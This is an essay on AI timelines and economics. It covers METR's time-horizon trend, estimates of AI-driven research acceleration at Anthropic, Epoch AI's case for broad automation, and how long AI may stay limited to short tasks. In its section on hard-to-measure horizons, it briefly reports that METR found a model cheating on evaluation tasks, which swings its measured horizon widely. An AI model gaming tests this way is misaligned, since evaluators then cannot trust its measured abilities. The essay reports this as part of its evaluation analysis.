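METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* includes computing for experiments and makes pessimistic assumptions about automation. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at zero, so Amdahl's law applies in full, and it assumes AI never takes over every task. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

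Automation directly causes only a small part of that increase. In the model, research output is proportional to

(L / (1 − α))^a × C^b

where L is human labour, C is computing and a is typically about 0.2. When the human-only share falls from a half to 1%, each remaining task gets 50 times as much human labour, but research output rises by a factor of only 50^0.2, or 2.2. Most of the rest comes from computing, which METR assumes will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The model also assumes that AI keeps taking over tasks as its software and computing improve. It therefore doesn't test what would happen if AI stopped at short ones.

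The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats coding and *research taste* as separate skills. Coding makes it faster to carry out experiments. Research taste is the ability to set directions, choose experiments and learn from their results. In the model, a laboratory automates coding first, and AI's taste later matches that of the best human researcher. Further improvements in coding then matter less, because the laboratory runs short of computing power for experiments. Better taste lets the laboratory learn more from the same chips, so improvements in taste drive the model's fastest intelligence explosions.

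Coding is mostly short-horizon work, but research taste involves both short and long horizons. An AI can learn to choose among small experiments because the results arrive quickly, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI sometimes predicts better than people which research ideas will work. Deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next two years is much harder to practise. Even in the AI Futures model, automating coding does not usually cause an immediate explosion in AI capabilities. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gave a 26% chance that AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything would arrive within a year of coding being automated, and a 43% chance within three years.

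### Speed-ups inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories now use AI in most of their research. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though more for some tasks than others. These reports describe how widely the laboratories use AI but don't measure how much it speeds up their research.

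For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of this acceleration.

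Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises one measurement that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, which found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

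Progress can speed up without automated research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's uncertainty about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it said it was plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

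METR's estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, where short-horizon AI should do best. It is good evidence that automating short tasks can speed up further progress on short tasks, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before at setting a research agenda or managing a team.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors), Mowshowitz (2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns had yet appeared. But a one-time gain would also look strong in its first year, so only a longer record could distinguish it from an explosion. In the example where productivity rises tenfold permanently, the field would make about three years' worth of progress in the first year, 1.4 in the second and 1.1 in the third, if researchers did not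 duplicate one another's work.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate METR's judgment into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. They had made those forecasts with an updated version of the model that separates coding from taste, and they were not confident about where it had gone wrong.

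### How much faster the researchers are working

Doubling overall progress requires more than doubling researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses three steps to estimate how much more.

1. AI improves through better software and through more computing for training. If each used to provide half of the progress and computing kept its old pace, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
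2. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic now needs a tenfold gain.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a roughly 12-fold gain, close to Cotra's guess. But the second step depends heavily on how much labour matters. With the labour exponent of 0.2 from METR's simpler model, doubling software progress would take 32 times as much labour.

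A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with how much research AI does alone. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI had fully automated 26% of the tasks and left the rest unchanged, the gain could have been at most 1.4-fold with σ at 0 and 2.2-fold with σ at 0.61. AI also helps with work that people still direct, and most of a tenfold gain in August would have had to come from making people faster at that work. This is possible but much harder to measure.

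Staff estimates are a weak check on this. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

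Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 firms in which coding agents significantly increased how much code developers wrote, but not how much software the firms shipped. An AI laboratory may gain more because it can use a better training program the same day, without waiting for customers or a product launch. Still, the study is a reason not to infer research speed from the share of code that AI writes.

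### Other sciences

Scientists outside AI research often have to wait for cells to grow, instruments to become free or patients to recover. Chan and colleagues point out that in AI research, AI can quickly test whether a change helped. In fields such as biology, it may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback.

If AI speeds up only the early stages of research, testing can become the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI raises the number of ideas the laboratory comes up with from 12 a month to 40. The laboratory still tests only ten, so its backlog of untested ideas grows by 30 a month instead of two.

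AI may still be useful even if the backlog grows. If it helps the laboratory pick the ten best ideas out of 40, the laboratory may learn more from each test. This works only if the AI's ranking predicts the results.

Earlier labour-saving tools did not cause an explosion of scientific progress. Epoch AI notes that specialised software libraries, and more recently AI coding tools, have automated much of the programming that research requires, while new equipment has reduced researchers' physical work. It considers the gains rather small, which suggests that speeding up some research tasks does little to make up for slow work on the others. This evidence is indirect, because ideas were also getting harder to find, which could have hidden part of the gain.

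### Epoch AI's case for broad automation

Epoch AI doubts that AI will raise growth mainly through research. It calculates that research and development (R&D) has caused only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Productivity grew by 1.9% a year, of which private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points and public R&D a similar amount. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

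Ordinary work is also a much larger target for automation than R&D, since the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Epoch AI estimates that a 10% increase in all labour raises output by about 6%, roughly five times as much as a 10% increase in R&D. Companies have another reason to automate ordinary work, because most of the benefits of R&D go to people outside the firm that pays for it.

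These figures may understate what research could do, because the spread of useful discoveries is hard to trace and part of the growth that Epoch AI attributes to new equipment depended on someone inventing it. Epoch AI also considers a more generous estimate, in which all growth in total factor productivity comes from research. On that estimate, a 10% increase in R&D spending raises output by about 3%, still only half the effect of more labour. Epoch AI also accepts that a technology that could fully automate R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, even if people used it for nothing else.

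The case for broad automation over automating research is weaker if AI can do only short tasks. AI that does only some tasks can't increase all of a country's labour tenfold, because the remaining tasks soon limit output. AI research could be worth more than its direct contribution if it produced AI that could do those remaining tasks. Most of the resulting output would come from ordinary work, as Epoch AI expects, but it would arrive sooner because AI research had sped up.

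Epoch AI replies that an AI able to automate research completely would need such a wide range of abilities that it would already have taken over many ordinary jobs. It judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks. The other four included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. Research jobs also require people to coordinate with others, use complicated software and keep large projects on course for a long time.

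AI research needs much less physical work than medicine, so laboratories may automate much of it before most other jobs are automated. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% in five months suggests that this has begun. This rise is consistent with Epoch AI's prediction, which is about complete automation, and the remaining 74% probably includes much of the long-running work that Epoch AI expects to be hardest to automate.

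## How long AI would stay limited to short tasks

If AI took over the rest of Anthropic's research within a year or two, and other work soon afterwards, the short-horizon stage would be too brief for most firms to reorganise around it. If AI remained unable to do some of that work for decades, that would hold back growth for a generation. METR's time horizons, the best evidence on how fast the limit is moving, have lengthened at a fairly steady rate since 2019, though only on work that can be checked quickly and automatically.

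### METR's trend

To find a model's horizon, METR has it attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and a third of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon.

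*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates the horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at two seconds and that of o3 (2025) at about 110 minutes. METR later revised its tasks and calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 110 days for November 2026, which is tenfold growth a year.

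These rates depend on which tasks METR includes. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the revised ones. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so measured growth was faster although the models were the same.

The horizons of the best models are now hard to measure. The revised set had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the attempts in which the model cheated, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

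Even without cheating, the result can depend on a few tasks or on the shape of the curve. In a separate analysis, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about seven if one counts only METR's private tasks, and to nine if one counts the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The second change lowers the horizon because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

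The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the measured human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every model's horizon were wrong by that factor, AI would reach any given task length only about five months earlier or later than the trend implies. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. This would make those tasks look too short, and the true trend could differ. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but the human times for most of these are estimates.

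### Extending the trend

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait until AI reaches a given task length is

doubling time × log₂(target length / present horizon)

Going from 16 hours to a work-month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 15 months at 131 days each. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, or two and a half years. The table also gives the wait from 40 hours, roughly the work week that the newest models have reached.

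| Doubling time | 16 hours to a work-month | 16 hours to a work-year | 40 hours to a work-month | 40 hours to a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 22 months | 45 months | 13 months | 36 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 15 months | 30 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 10 months | 20 months | 6 months | 17 months |

In the middle row, the horizon grows from a work week in November 2026 to a work-month in about August 2027 and a work-year in late 2028. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that it would reach a work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so progress has been faster than even the early end of their range implied. Cotra also expected slower progress, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Her median forecast in January 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40.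 Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November the best models were near the top of her range.

The extrapolation assumes that nothing slows the trend over a 50-fold increase in task length, far beyond anything METR has measured well. It also describes 50% success on tidy software tasks. AI can have a much shorter horizon on other work, but if that horizon grows at the same rate, AI will reach the same task length there, only later. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern for reliability, with horizons at 80% success four to six times shorter than at 50% but doubling about equally fast. At 131 days per doubling, a fivefold gap would take ten months to close, and a 100-fold gap about two years and five months.

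METR has some evidence for such a constant gap. The horizons it estimated in other fields differed greatly in length but also grew exponentially. In METR's own set of tasks, messier ones were harder, but Kwa and colleagues saw no sign that progress on them was levelling off.

Ramez Naam's figures from inside AI companies suggest that real task horizons are falling further behind forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the tasks that OpenAI's staff gave its models with two forecasts, one based on METR's chart and one from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. Between June and October 2026, the real horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than either forecast predicted. According to Faisal, Naam found that the gap with *AI 2027* roughly tripled. If this continued, METR's trend could reach a work-year while the horizon on ordinary research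 tasks stayed below a day.

Four months is a short record, though, and staff who get a better model will probably give it harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam also had to convert scores on a general capability index into METR's horizons, because METR had not measured all the models. Critics replied that Anthropic might be far ahead of other companies, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was among the models that fell short in Hong's tests. There is good evidence of a gap, but much less evidence that it is growing.

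### Faster or slower than exponential

Small changes in the doubling time add up. If every doubling took 131 days, AI would go from 16-hour tasks to work-year tasks in 30 months. If the next doubling took 131 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, AI would get there in 22 months, and after about three years and seven months no task would be too long for it. If each doubling instead took 20% more time than the last, reaching work-year tasks would take more than four and a half years.

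*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, takes seriously the possibility that the length of tasks AI can do will grow faster than exponentially. One reason to expect this is that each doubling may require less new skill than the one before. Someone who can plan a one-year project, keep track of it and recover when it goes wrong can probably manage a two-year project too. Going from a one-hour task to a two-hour one may take more new skill than that.

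Skill at short tasks has so far carried over to long ones less well in AI than in people. A firm may hire an engineer after a week's trial, and success in that week is a fair guide to how the engineer will do over several years. AI models can already pass many such trials without being able to do the job.

A weaker argument is that a superintelligent AI could do tasks of any length, so horizons must grow faster than exponentially to reach that point. This assumes superintelligence will arrive. Someone who doubts that could start from the same premise and conclude that present methods won't produce superintelligence.

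The measurements offer limited support. METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. Growth has since sped up, but some of the speedup may come from models crossing the easy stretch between two and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about three and a half minutes.

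Easier doublings below 30 minutes can't explain all of the growth in the time horizon. In METR's revised figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days. Nguyen and Fithian found that above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty. Models have been improving faster, and there is no sign yet that later doublings are easier.

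*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised figures, expects the fast growth to end and slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027. It links the slowdown to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. AI companies used to spend little of their computing on this, so they could expand it quickly. If reinforcement learning rises from 1% of a company's training computation to 50%, it grows 50-fold without any new chips. After that, it can at most double unless the company gets more chips. The 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no slowdown yet, but the prediction allows until the end of 2027 for one to appear.

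### Why slow work might soon follow

AI may not need longer training to do longer tasks if it learns to repair its own mistakes. As with chains of short tasks, if it leaves a tenth as many mistakes unrepaired, it can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. A model that repaired every mistake could do tasks of any length.

Models have become better at this. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 only twice. But o1 gave up too early 16 times, compared with GPT-4's eight, perhaps partly because the tasks it failed were harder. Both struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback. An AI can fix a program that crashes, but the pump company's badly chosen alarm setting produces no error message.

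Where results take years, developers could train AI on the opinions of experienced people, as Cotra suggested in 2020. METR's November tests give a first indication of progress. A year earlier, every model had scored "clearly below the bar" at designing AI evaluations. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, although METR's staff still did not find any of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people in another test, which involved scoring philosophical arguments.

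This is progress on judgment, but it was measured on very few tasks, and a model trained on experts' scores would also learn their mistakes. Such a model would still be good enough for many firms, because if it judged as well as a good manager, it could take over the manager's work even if neither could predict far ahead.

AI might also shorten the short-horizon stage by speeding up its own development. Cotra argued in November 2026 that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz gives a similar date for AI that fully runs its own improvement. Even without compounding, halving the doubling time from 131 days to about 66 would take AI from week-long to year-long work tasks in about 12 months. But the latest doubling times probably already include some of this acceleration, so applying all of it to them would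 count part of it twice.

The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI found faster progress mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have focused their training. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### What could keep AI on short tasks

When work takes years to show results, AI developers have few chances to learn from them. Suppose it takes two years to find out whether a head of engineering was a good choice. A developer could test an AI's choices at 1,000 firms at once, but would still have to wait two years for the results before trying an improved method. Old personnel files could provide more cases, but they only show how well the people who got the job performed.

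People can learn to hire without seeing thousands of cases because they draw on what they know about human behaviour from the rest of their lives. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about human behaviour. The shortage of examples is therefore a serious obstacle to training AI directly on outcomes that take a long time to appear, but a smaller one if the AI's general knowledge carries over.

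People also have the advantage of learning on the job. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI succeeded about as often as one would expect from the contractors' times, but less often than one would expect from the maintainers'. A 40-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only two to eight hours of work by someone who knows the project. A new employee closes that gap over several months, but a model that starts each project afresh can't unless the firm writes down what the model needs to know or developers find a way for it to keep learning.

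Training methods also work better for tasks with quick results. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so it has helped most in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Companies can keep making large gains on work they can score, so they have less reason to spend money on the rest. That would change if slow work became the main constraint on their customers, because the price of that work would then rise.

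None of these obstacles looks permanent. For short-horizon AI to be more than a passing stage, each would have to last for many years while researchers at several rich companies worked to remove it. If they succeeded, the only remaining limit would be the wait for real-world results, such as those of a clinical trial.

### Whether firms could reorganise in time

The growth models describe the economy after firms have given AI all the short tasks it can do, but AI may move beyond short tasks before firms get that far. With computers, the full gains took five to seven years to appear in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's sample, and factories took decades to rebuild around electric motors. If AI's time horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow about 16,000-fold in five years. If it doubled every 196 days, it would grow more than 600-fold. At these rates, a field in which AI's time horizon is now 100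 times shorter than in programming would reach the present programming level in two and a half to three and a half years.

Suppose the pump company spends $10 million dividing its projects into one-day tasks for AI, which saves $3 million a year. It needs more than three years to recover the money. If AI can manage whole projects after two years, the reorganisation will have saved only $6 million before it is out of date. A company that expects this may put off reorganising, which makes a fully developed short-horizon economy even less likely. It would do better to spend money on things any future AI could use, such as good records, thorough tests and access to its systems.

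AI could speed up reorganisation by converting records and writing procedures, but reorganisation would have to become several times faster for most firms to finish before the short-horizon stage ends. AI companies may be among the few organisations that do finish in time, since one of the OpenAI teams described earlier built its work around coding agents within five months. Most of the economy could see a few years of partial automation, followed by AI with fewer limits that firms would then need time to adopt.

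That conclusion depends on AI's judgment improving nearly as fast as its programming. If AI could do year-long software projects but stayed mediocre at choosing products and staff for 20 years, firms would have plenty of time to reorganise, and the weak links would be the same decisions as today.

### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree by about 20 years on how long AI will stay limited to short tasks. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update gives one of the shortest forecasts. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the soonest forecast among them gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is the estimated speed-up at Anthropic. *METR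 Time Horizons* is slightly more cautious, with a median forecast of three years to artificial general intelligence, even with the slowdown it expects.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events.

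Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups answered different questions. AI could replace AI researchers long before it beat the best professionals in every office job, because a single difficult occupation would delay the broader milestone. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic and its latest time horizons. But "virtually all tasks" is nearly as broad as the panel's milestone, so the two groups do expect very different futures. The AI Futures Project expects faster AI research to extend progress to the remaining kinds of work within months, while the panel's dates allow for some of that work to remain beyond AI for decades.

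If the first forecast is right, short-horizon AI would be little more than a stage in product development. If the second is right, it could last about 20 years, as long as personal computers took to spread through offices, which gave firms time to reorganize around them. METR's evaluation-design task should soon help show which forecast is right. If the AI Futures Project is right, by the end of 2027 models will be producing evaluations that METR's staff want to use.
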